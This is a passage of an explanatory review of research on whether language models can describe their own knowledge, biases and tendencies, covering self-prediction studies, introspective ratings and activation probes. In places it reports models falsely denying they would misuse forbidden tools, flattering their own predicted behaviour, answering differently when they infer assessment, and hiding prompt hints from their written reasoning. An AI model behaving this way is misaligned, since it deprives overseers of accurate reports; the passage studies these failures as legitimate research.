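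These numbers are consistent because the model is continuing two different texts. In one, the next word continues a sentence about a child, while in the other it answers a question about a sentence, and "No" may be a common answer to such questions whatever the sentence is. Even here, "Yes" is more probable for the grammatical sentence than for the ungrammatical one. A researcher who compared these two probabilities would find knowledge that the model's answers don't show.

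Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the probabilities that six language models assigned to text with the models' responses to requests. The models are now old: three fairly small Flan-T5 models and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing a sensible word (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview) and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and each request was worded in three ways. The probabilities generally gave results as good as the responses did, or better. The less a request resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the less the responses agreed with the probabilities.

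Hu and Levy concluded that poor answers to questions about grammar are not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. Other researchers had inferred such a lack after questioning GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Newer models may answer these questions much better, but the argument about method doesn't depend on how good the models are. Checking a model's answers against its probabilities has also become harder. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of any token they chose in one of its models. If a company publishes only a model's text, outside researchers can still observe the model's choices, but they can't tell how close the alternatives were in probability.

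None of these questions required the models to state a rule. Most native speakers can tell that "Every child have studied" is wrong, though many would struggle to explain why. A model with the invented probabilities above couldn't even reliably tell that the sentence is wrong, so its knowledge of grammar would be tacit in a way that a native speaker's isn't.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) ran a stricter test on 21 open models, whose probabilities anyone can compute. A model's answers about grammar may agree with its own probabilities because it has some access to them, or only because both are mostly correct. To tell these explanations apart, Song and colleagues used a second model with nearly the same knowledge. If the first model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should predict them better than the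 second model's answers do.

The models failed, as the paper's title suggests. They may still have answered many questions correctly, because one can judge a sentence correctly without consulting one's own habits of speech. But a linguist can't assume that a model's answers describe the grammar that particular model follows when it writes. People did better in the studies that compared their stated weights with their choices.

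### Rejecting a stereotype and choosing by it

Someone may sincerely say that he treats men and women alike and still prefer men as colleagues. Psychologists try to detect such attitudes with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. Pairing men with careers and women with family faster than the other way round may indicate that someone associates them that way.

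Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to language models by looking at choices instead of speed. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes their Word Association Test, in which the model matches a list of words, such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen", with two names, such as John and Sara. Suppose the list contains eight words about careers and eight about the home. Random matching would give each name about four of each. If the model gives John seven career words and two home words, leaving Sara with one and six, its choices follow the stereotype.

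Bai and colleagues found that models which showed no bias on explicit tests still made stereotyped associations of this kind, about race as well as gender. They also found bias when models had to choose between people. For example, a researcher could ask which of two employees should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on childcare.

The two tests may measure different things. Asking a model whether women are worse managers than men tests whether it endorses a claim, while having it match words with names tests whether it has learned which words tend to go together. Someone can know a stereotype without believing it. If so, the questions and the task are about different information, so the comparison fails the first of Shanks and St. John's two conditions and the results don't show a dissociation.

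Research on people gives this objection some support. Psychologists have long disagreed about what the Implicit Association Test measures. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), one view is that it reflects regularities in people's surroundings rather than deep-seated prejudice. Simple programs that learn only which words occur together in ordinary text produce associations similar to people's. A language model is trained on far more text, so it has very likely learned the same associations.

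The objection is weaker for decisions. If a model answers that men and women make equally good managers but keeps recommending John over an equally qualified Sara, its recommendations conflict with its answer. We can't explain them by saying only that the model has learned about stereotypes, because it is also using them. But only a pattern over many pairs of names would be evidence of bias, since the model has to name someone even when two candidates are equally good.

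Another response is to ask the model about its own choices. In *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), researchers first measured a model's implicit bias and then had the model reflect on it, so that both measures concerned the same social groups. *Could you be wrong* reports that ChatGPT, when questioned about its associations, immediately pointed out the bias in them. This suggests that the model could put the stereotype behind its choices into words but hadn't done so. But the question may have prompted the admission. To check this, a researcher could ask the same question after a set of choices that doesn't follow any stereotype. If the model still reports bias, its admissions are weak evidence that it can describe what guided its choices.

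The title of *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* indicates that having models reason before they answer also reduces implicit bias, but only selectively. Similarly, Berry and Broadbent found that people made better use of instructions when they talked aloud. If a model states principles but does not follow them in a quick choice, writing them down first may allow them to influence the choice.

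### Stating a rule that the model applies

Stereotypes are hard to study in this way because nobody knows exactly what rule, if any, a model's choices follow. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by choosing the rules themselves, as Reber did with his artificial grammar. Their models learned to sort texts into two groups according to a simple rule. They then tested whether the models could state the rule, by choosing it from several options or writing it in their own words.

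Suppose the rule is that a text belongs to the first group if it contains the word "river". A model might sort every example correctly by looking for texts about nature, if those were the only ones that mentioned a river. It would then be unfair to mark the model down for not mentioning the word. Sherburn and colleagues therefore also tested the models on texts unlike those they had learned from. Here, a researcher could include a sentence about the film *Mystic River* and a sentence about a forest with no river in it. If the model sorts both correctly, we have better reason to think it learned the intended rule and to expect it to state that rule.

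In one version of the experiment, Sherburn and colleagues further trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, to sort the texts. The trained model couldn't state the rules by default. The researchers suggest that the extra training may have done little more than add a linear classifier at the end of the model. Such a classifier would score the last activation, as a probe does, and use the score to choose the label. The rule would then lie in the classifier's numbers, which the model uses but can't put into words. An observer could print out the numbers and perhaps work out what they do. Sherburn and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and there are others. For instance, training a model to reply only with labels might make it worse at replying in any other way. GPT-3 is also far less capable than current models, so its failure is weak evidence about whether they could state such rules.

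In another version, the models got no extra training and instead saw up to 128 labelled examples in the prompt. This makes the rule easier to state, but a correct statement is harder to interpret. The examples are still in the prompt when the model states the rule, so it can work the rule out from them, as any reader could. It may have sorted the texts some other way. A researcher could check by finding texts that the stated rule and a plausible rival rule would sort differently, and seeing which rule the model's labels follow.

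## Asking language models about themselves

A model may also describe its own character correctly without any special knowledge of itself. Suppose a model answers that it would never blackmail anyone, and it never does. The answer may come from self-knowledge, or the model may only have learned from its training text that AI assistants don't blackmail people.

Philosophers call a person's special way of knowing her own mental states privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a 2026 paper on whether models have such access, gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to rely on your face or what you tell them. To test a model for privileged access, researchers compare its answers about itself with those of an outsider who has the same evidence. They have done this for temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a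 model picks its tokens. A second model that sees the same prompt and text can infer the first model's temperature at least as accurately as the first model can. Even when the first model is right, its answer rests on evidence that is available to others.

### Predicted and measured behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compares models' predictions about themselves with their behaviour in nine tests, including tests of discrimination, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. Blandfort and Pawar used nine models from six companies and ran the three most capable (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

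One test measured how readily a model gives in to a user who is wrong. The model answers 20 exam questions in each of 57 subjects, and whenever it gets one right, the user insists on a different answer. Its rate for a subject is the share of correct answers it then abandons. Blandfort and Pawar also asked the model in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer. They then correlated the predicted and measured rates across the 23 subjects they had kept for the final comparison. A high correlation means that the model tended to predict higher rates for the subjects in which it gave in more often. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero, even if the average is right. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject.

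They made predictions in several other ways too, and averaged the correlations over all the models and tests:

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its behaviour in substitute scenarios | 0.14 |
| Its answers about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
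| Its answers about AI agents in general, given the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models predicted much better when they saw the exact items, but they did just as well when the question was about "capable AI agents in general", which Blandfort and Pawar call the generic-subject control. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance. Given the uncertainty, the question about the model itself could have an advantage of at most about 0.03.

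The 0.35 for other models' answers is higher than the 0.24 partly because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual mistakes. The 0.24 comes from one model at a time. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison by checking each model's answers about itself against every model's behaviour. The answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and 0.25 with the behaviour of the others.

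Models also showed no privileged access to their own behavior when they were given records of it. Those that saw their measured rates in some situations predicted their rates in the rest with a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, an outside model given the same records, reached 0.28.

### How much there is to know about one model

A low correlation means little if a model hardly differs from other models. Suppose every model finds law harder than geography. A model could then predict its own exam results by knowing about law and geography, and there would be nothing left for self-knowledge to add. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated the self-specific share of each model's behaviour, which is

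1 − (*r*/*c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models. The ceiling *c* is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, given that the measured rates partly reflect chance. For example, if a model's true rate of giving in is 30%, its measured rate on 20 questions will often be 20% or 40%. Suppose *c* is 0.9. If *r* is 0.6, then *r*/*c* is about 0.67 and its square is 0.44, so 56% of the reliable variation is specific to this model. If *r* is 0.88, the share is 4%.

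The estimates ranged from about 4% for knowledge of exam subjects to about 97% for a test in which the model works for an airline and a customer demands something the rules forbid. They are upper limits, because a model may differ from others in ways it could never report. The airline test had only seven situations to compare, so its correlations are unreliable. The discrimination test is more informative because it had 33 conditions and a self-specific share of about 76%, which left a model plenty to know about itself. Yet models that saw the exact items reached 0.26 whether the question was about themselves or about AI agents in general.

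These answers may still reflect a little self-knowledge. The answers of models that had seen the items improved the prediction even after controlling for how other models behaved, with a partial correlation of 0.12. Most of this improvement came from the tests of discrimination and giving in. This is weak evidence, because a model can also improve the prediction by reading the items well in a way that other models' behaviour doesn't capture.

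### Whether the control is fair

The generic-subject control has a weakness, because a model asked about AI agents in general might imagine what it would do itself and report that, much as someone asked what people find funny may think of what makes her laugh. The model's answers to the two questions would then be equally accurate because both drew on self-knowledge.

The original wording made this more likely, because the situation description addressed the model as "you" even when the final question was about other agents. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions in the third person and tried them on six smaller models. With the exact items, asking about the model itself gave 0.37 and asking about a typical agent gave 0.38. Without them, both did badly, at 0.07 and 0.06.

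Models could still be using themselves as a template for other models. If they were, their answers should fit their own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour, but the two figures above, 0.27 and 0.25, differ little. In an earlier comparison, models' predictions of exam results did fit the model making the prediction better than the one it was asked about (0.28 against 0.21), as we would expect if the models had tried the questions themselves. But this advantage didn't hold up on the subjects that Blandfort and Pawar had set aside.

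Models often answered exactly zero when asked about themselves but gave a higher figure when asked about agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar checked whether these differences matched how a model's behaviour differed from that of other models, and found no sign that they did.

### Denial and flattery

The one consistent difference when models were asked about themselves was that they predicted better results than they did for AI agents in general. In the six tests where a high rate is harmful, their predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower. In PropensityBench, which tests whether agents under pressure use a forbidden tool, every model said it never would, and these predictions were 42 points too low on average. Models also predicted higher exam scores for themselves than for agents in general.

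A model that gives a false denial may still have the knowledge but not state it, because training taught it to avoid incriminating answers. For questions that people are embarrassed to answer, survey researchers show one group a list of harmless activities and another group the same list with the embarrassing one added, and ask each person only how many of the activities they have done. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of the second group have done the embarrassing thing, though nobody has admitted to it. Blandfort and Pawar adapted this method for six models and four tests, and the resulting predictions had an average correlation of zero with behaviour.

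Blandfort and Pawar also asked questions in slang and added that models do this sort of thing all the time. With this wording, Llama 4 Maverick stopped denying everything on PropensityBench and reached a correlation of 0.47. Other models kept denying it or gave uninformative answers. So Llama 4 Maverick seems to have had relevant knowledge, whether about itself or about AI agents, that it hadn't stated. They didn't find a question that worked for the other models, but one may still exist.

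### Watching a model in other situations

A model's behaviour in similar situations, like its answers, may be poor evidence of what it will do. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write substitute scenarios from a description of each test, ran the original model through them, and counted how often it misbehaved. The rate of misbehaviour in these scenarios predicted the model's behaviour in the real tests with a correlation of only 0.14.

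The models' behaviour may depend so much on the details of a situation that they have little general disposition for their answers to describe. Or the substitute scenarios may have been poor copies. When the writer saw the original scenarios about blackmail and other serious misconduct, it reproduced their format, an inbox full of emails, but rarely the pressure that had led models to misbehave. The correlation for that test was 0.27, compared with 0.56 when the writer had not seen the originals. A behavioural measure can therefore fail in much the same way as a questionnaire, by presenting the wrong situation.

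The more capable models didn't describe themselves noticeably more accurately. In the four tests suited to this comparison, the correlations for their answers about themselves were only 0.02 higher than those for smaller models. The uncertainty range for this difference is −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

### Personality questionnaires

Some researchers give models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure personality. According to Martorell's *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (2026), Han and colleagues found in *The Personality Illusion* that training a model to be a helpful assistant also makes its answers stable and humanlike, but that these answers are dissociated from its behaviour.

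Stable answers from a person are some evidence of a real trait, since someone who calls himself cautious year after year has had many chances to notice if he isn't. Training can make a model's answers stable without affecting its choices. Whenever someone asks, a model might agree that it thinks before it acts, and still accept every reckless bet. The answers aren't always stable, either. Other researchers have found that they depend on how the questionnaire orders and labels the options, and that models give more socially desirable answers when they can infer that someone is assessing them.

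However, Serapio-García and colleagues found that questionnaires measured personality more reliably and validly in larger models. They checked the scores against other questionnaires and against text that the models wrote. A model that describes itself as friendly and writes in a friendly way may pass both checks, but we still wouldn't know how it decides when being friendly conflicts with another goal.

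### A question can change the state it asks about

A model's answer about its current state is harder to check against its behaviour. Martorell compared such answers with probes instead. In the first version of his paper, Llama 3.2 3B chatted with a simulated user about everyday topics. After each reply, he asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. He kept these questions out of the conversation history so they couldn't affect later replies.

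If a researcher records only the digit a model is most likely to write, the ratings take just a few values. Martorell therefore used the probabilities of all ten digits to calculate the expected rating, Σ *i* · *p*(*i*), where *p*(*i*) is the probability of digit *i*. If the model gives 4 a probability of 0.3, 5 a probability of 0.5 and 6 a probability of 0.2, its rating is 4.9. These ratings correlated with the probe scores for the preceding reply (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.76). Martorell concluded that small models can track their own emotional states.

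Martorell, now writing with Bianchi, reaches a much less favourable conclusion in a later version. They tested eight models with up to 27 billion weights, each in 100 conversations, and used a probe to score the model's state twice, once in its last reply before the question and once just before it gave its rating. The ratings explained 2.0% of the variance in the first score and 13.6% in the second. Both figures are inflated because they average only the combinations of model and state that showed a significant positive association.

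Asking the question also shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary continuation of the conversation. Neutral questions, such as how long the last reply was, had a similar effect, so the shift doesn't come from thinking about happiness in particular. Because asking changes the scores, the ratings aren't a reliable record of how the model was doing before the question.

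The two versions differ in several ways, so it is hard to say why their results are so different. One likely reason is that the later analysis adjusts for how far the conversation has gone. If a model's ratings and its probe scores both fall steadily over ten turns, they will be correlated even if the ratings reflect no other changes.

The ratings do depend on something inside the model. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along the direction for happiness, the happiness rating changed as expected. But ratings of different states tended to rise and fall together, while the probe scores didn't. In six of seven models, a state's rating was less strongly associated with its own probe than with the best of the other three. That comparison is a little unfair, since the best of three probes will often have a stronger association by chance. The models' ratings of their own states also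 resembled their ratings of the user's, which is better evidence that a model may be reporting the general mood of the conversation.

The probes may have missed the states that Martorell and Bianchi wanted to measure, perhaps by picking up the emotion a reply expresses instead. They answer that even then, a rating that doesn't track the tone of the model's last reply is a poor measure of its state. That seems right for ratings obtained with this one wording and no chance to reason first. A model's attention layers could in principle use the text before the question, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that this happened in the models they tested.

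Questions can affect people in a similar way. Karim Kassam and Wendy Mendes reported in 2013 that people's bodies react differently to emotional situations depending on whether someone asks about their feelings. Describing a face can also make people worse at picking it out, as in the bank robbery experiments.

### Models that predict themselves better than others do

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. The best-known evidence in favour comes from *Looking Inward*, in which Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about the replies they would give to imaginary prompts. For example, a model might be asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

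Without special training, models predicted their own replies little better than someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own replies, and trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of questions about Llama's replies. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted them correctly 31.8% of the time. When they swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own replies correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted them correctly 36.6% of the time, so the result doesn't depend on which model is more capable. Training on more examples didn't close the gap.

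Llama also learned more than the training questions taught it. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it predicted itself perfectly, it would give "a" a probability of 0.7 as the second letter of its answer. Llama was trained only on the most likely answer to each question, but its probabilities afterwards came much closer to how often it gave each reply. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's replies by training it on 1,000 replies from a different model. Without further training on questions about itself, it predicted its new replies correctly 35.4% of the time, while its predictions matched its old replies only 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions would have fitted its old replies better than its new ones.

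Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, first working out internally what it would write and then reading off the second letter. A person asked for the second letter of the first fruit that comes to mind can likewise think "banana" and answer "a", even if she had no prior opinion about which fruits she tends to name. This explanation also fits the failures. The models couldn't predict the main character of a story they would write or how long a reply would be, perhaps because they can't work through a long text internally before giving a one-word answer.

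But a model may predict itself well only because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes research that found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what this similarity would explain. Song and colleagues also accounted for similarity and found no privileged access, but they didn't test Binder's trained models. Lindsey accepts that models have special access to the concepts they have learned, but denies that these experiments show that models have any awareness of their own processing.

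*Me, Myself, and π*, another paper from 2026, proposes a test that doesn't require a model to describe itself. The model gets a secret word and writes ten indirect clues, and a fresh copy of the same model has to guess the word from them. If the copy does better with these clues than with clues from other models, the first model may have used what it knows about how it reads clues. That knowledge would be tacit, since it would show only in the choice of clues. Similarity is again a rival explanation, because the copy makes the same associations as the first model and could find the clues easy even if the first model didn't use any knowledge of itself.

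### One reply and a general tendency

The papers by Binder and colleagues and by Blandfort and Pawar disagree less than their titles suggest. Both teams tested whether models can predict when they will give in to a user, and neither found that models had an advantage in predicting themselves. After training in Binder's experiments, Llama predicted this about itself correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama correctly 76.5% of the time.

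Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models using Binder's method. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But when they asked it how often it would behave in certain ways, the correlation between its answers and its behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models showed the same pattern, with at most small changes in how well they could report their general behaviour.

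Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can find information about a single reply in the activations it computes while reading the prompt. A tendency to give in 30% of the time consists in what the model does across many conversations, so it isn't present in any one set of activations. Ryle took a similar view of what a chess player knows. Blandfort and Pawar offer their account as a hypothesis and haven't looked inside a model to test it.

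Binder's main result already rules out much of what the generic-subject control is meant to detect. GPT-4o presumably knows as much about AI models in general as Llama does, and it had thousands of examples of Llama's replies, yet it predicted those replies less accurately than Llama did. The result therefore seems to hold for short replies, but it doesn't extend to general tendencies. After training of this kind, Llama's answers about its own discrimination did become more accurate, but only because its behaviour had become more like that of other models.

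Training on general tendencies had somewhat better results. Blandfort and Pawar measured how much more often each model agreed that it would do something when agreeing meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". They then trained models on the models' own rates of answering "yes". On new topics, the correlation between Llama's predictions of this difference and the measured difference rose from 0.46 to 0.93. The training also changed how the models behaved, so the researchers measured them again before scoring the predictions. In the discrimination test, all four models trained in this way gained some accuracy that a change towards typical behaviour couldn't explain. On other tests the gains were inconsistent.

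### Dispositions and preferences learned in training

Other researchers give a model an unusual disposition and then ask the model about it. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, conclude that language models are aware of behaviours they have learned. For example, a developer might train a model on thousands of bets in which the riskier option is always the right answer, but no example mentions risk or boldness. If the model then describes itself as bold, it has put into words a pattern that was only implicit in its training examples.

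In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to give certain weights to different attributes when making choices, much as the people choosing flats weighed price and distance from work. (These are weights in a decision, not the weights of the network.) When asked for the weights as numbers, the models reported them accurately. Further training made their reports even more accurate, and the improvement carried over to decisions the researchers hadn't trained them to make. GPT-3 had failed at a similar task when Sherburn and colleagues trained it to sort texts.

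Blandfort and Pawar didn't test either group's models, so neither group's results have been checked against the generic-subject control. Both would probably pass. If training has taught a model to give a flat's ceiling height three times as much weight as its rent, a description of AI agents in general won't contain that ratio. Researchers hadn't deliberately trained any such peculiarity into most of the models that Blandfort and Pawar questioned, and the general picture of an AI assistant was often the best available guess.

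A harder test would be to show a second model the same training examples and ask it to describe the first. The second model might well find the weights, because a researcher can calculate them from enough choices. The first model's report would then not count as introspection under Binder and colleagues' definition, since another model could derive the same fact from the training data. A correct report would still be useful to someone who only wants to know what guides the first model's choices, provided that the researcher has checked it against the choices the model makes now.

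Plunkett's models were also told which attributes the question was about. Models do worse when they have to identify an influence themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct answer always came first in the prompt's multiple-choice examples. Models followed this pattern but generally gave other reasons when asked to explain their answers. In other experiments, models used hints planted in the prompt but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave other reasons for their choices, but they couldn't see the pattern, whereas the models had every example in the prompt.

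## Probes: reading knowledge from a model's activations

When a model answers wrongly or leaves out the real reason for a choice, the numbers it computed along the way may still contain the right answer or reason. Researchers look for this information with probes, which don't rely on what the model writes about itself. A researcher using a probe must already know the right answers to a set of examples.

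### How researchers fit a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to tell from a model's activations whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. She collects a few thousand questions and pairs each with a correct answer, labeled 1, and an incorrect answer, labeled 0. She then runs the model on every question-answer pair and saves the activation *h* at the last token of the answer, because *h* can reflect all the text up to that point.

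Next she picks a layer and fits *w* and *b*, usually by logistic regression. This method turns the score *s = w · h + b* into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), and adjusts *w* and *b* until these probabilities are as close as possible to the labels. If activations had only two numbers, she might get *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. An answer with the activation (1.2, 0.4) would then score 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82 that it is correct. An answer with the activation (0.3, 0.9) would score −0.8, which gives a probability of 0.31. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model's own weights.

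She repeats this for every layer, chooses the best layer on a second set of questions, and tests the chosen probe on a third. If she chose and tested on the same questions, the result would look too good, because chance usually helps the best of 30 layers score highest. The test questions should also differ from the others in any feature the probe could use as a shortcut. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, fitted probes to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Their arguments had 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics, and they always tested a probe on a structure they had not used to fit it.

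They report the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Because a probe needs labels, researchers can fit one only where somebody knows the answers. In 2022 Burns and colleagues tried to find a direction for truth without labels. They paired each statement with its negation and searched for a direction that scored one as true and the other as false, without specifying which. Critics objected that truth is only one of many properties that separate a statement from its negation. If the prompt mentions someone's opinion, for instance, one statement agrees with it and the other doesn't.

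### K and hidden knowledge

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled answers to test whether models contain more factual knowledge than they express. Its measure, *K*, works for both outputs and activations. Each candidate answer to a question gets a score, and *K* is the share of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher.

Suppose the question is which company built the Corvane 12, an imaginary bus. The correct answer is Delmar, and there are four incorrect ones.

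| Answer | Probability that the model writes it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Delmar (correct) | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Hexley | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Norrin | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Pell | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Tamsin | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The model gives Delmar a higher probability than Pell and Tamsin but a lower one than Hexley and Norrin, so *K* = 2/4 = 0.5. The probe scores Delmar above all four, so *K* = 1. If asked, this model would most often answer "Hexley". *K* depends only on the order of the answers, so it can be perfect even though the probe gives Delmar less than a 50% chance of being correct.

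Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if at least one score based on its internal computations has a higher average *K* than every score based on its output probabilities, by more than chance would explain.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about whom someone is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician or who wrote a book. The answers are hard to guess and mostly unambiguous. Each model answered each question 1,000 times with some randomness, and once more by taking the most probable token at every step. In 64% of cases the listed correct answer didn't appear, so the researchers added it to the candidate answers. Another language model judged which answers were correct, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its judgments by hand.

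They compared the probe with three output scores. The first was the probability of the whole answer. The second adjusted this probability for length, since each extra token lowers it. For the third, they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability of the option "correct".

If researchers make up the wrong answers used to fit a probe, the model may assign them all a low probability, and the probe may learn to detect improbable answers instead of wrong ones. If they use the model's ordinary mistakes, most wrong answers come from questions the model can't answer, and the probe may learn only to recognise those questions. Gekhman and colleagues therefore fitted the probe on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, they used that answer as the correct example and took a wrong one from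 200 attempts sampled with much more randomness.

In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher *K* than the best output score. The gap averaged 40% in relative terms (0.7 against 0.5, for example), with 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. The output score based on asking the model whether a proposed answer was correct always worked better than the other two, so the models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them.

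One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, giving eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. *K* was 3/8 when answers were scored by their probability, 5/8 when Gemma was asked whether each was correct, and 8/8 when the probe scored them. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

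For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was correct. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never generated it. This share falls to 7.2% when it includes only questions where the model also never gave a correct answer in any other wording and assigned the listed answer a probability below 1%.

Luck explains very little of this. The researchers' counts work out to more than 200 different answers per marriage question, so a random ranking would put the correct one first less than once in 200 attempts. The probe also can't have succeeded just by favouring answers to which the model assigns a high probability, because the model assigned the correct ones very low probabilities. Mistakes by the judging model are a more realistic worry. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that a single wrong label can turn a perfect ranking into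 an imperfect one or the reverse, though their manual check found few mistakes.

The practical benefit was smaller than one might expect from the 40% gap. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

All of this knowledge can be put into words. The researchers took the facts, such as "Volvo Buses makes the Volvo B58", from a public database. "Hidden" means only that the model's output probabilities rank the answers less well than the probe does. Even 1,000 failed attempts don't show that the model can't state a fact, because the researchers used only one wording for each question and told the model to reply with only the answer. Asking about the same fact from the other direction might have worked, since GPT-4.1's success in naming a spouse depended on which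 of the two people the question mentioned.

### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn to do a task that the model never learned. Suppose the task is to label each word as a noun, a verb or some other part of speech. If an activation identified only the word, a flexible probe could still memorise that "table" is usually a noun. It would score well even though the activation contained no information about grammar.

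Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 labels at random and keeps it in every sentence, so "table" might always count as a verb and "the" as a number. The model can't have learned these labels, so they reasoned that a probe can get them right only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Their results for one layer of ELMo, an early language model, included the following:

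| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model. Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

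Other researchers agreed that probes need controls but disliked this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that real words such as "love" can be nouns or verbs depending on the sentence, whereas the control task gives each word a fixed label, so the best strategy is to memorise the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its method looked highly selective in other tests but still got 74.5% of the random labels right, which suggests that the model's representations can help with learning them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how briefly the labels can be described given the activations, so that a complicated probe counts against the result.

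Control tasks remain in use, and researchers now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still defines selectivity as Hewitt and Liang did. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied activations from different points in a model's reasoning and fitted probes to predict which copies would succeed. Copies from early points succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting the position. To control for this, they shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and fitted control probes to the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

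Memorisation by the probe doesn't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results well. The probe was linear, and they removed the test questions from its training examples. It couldn't have learned who makes the Volvo B58 from questions about other products, but it could have learned what correct answers tend to look like, for instance that "BMW engines" is not the name of a company.

Villuri and colleagues had a model write its own conclusions from premises, and found that ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted correctness better than a probe did (AUC 0.95 against 0.82 for a model with 4 billion weights). Many of the bad conclusions were fragments, which a reader could spot without access to activations. Gekhman's candidate answers are mostly short names, which offer fewer clues of this kind, but the same check would be worth doing on them.

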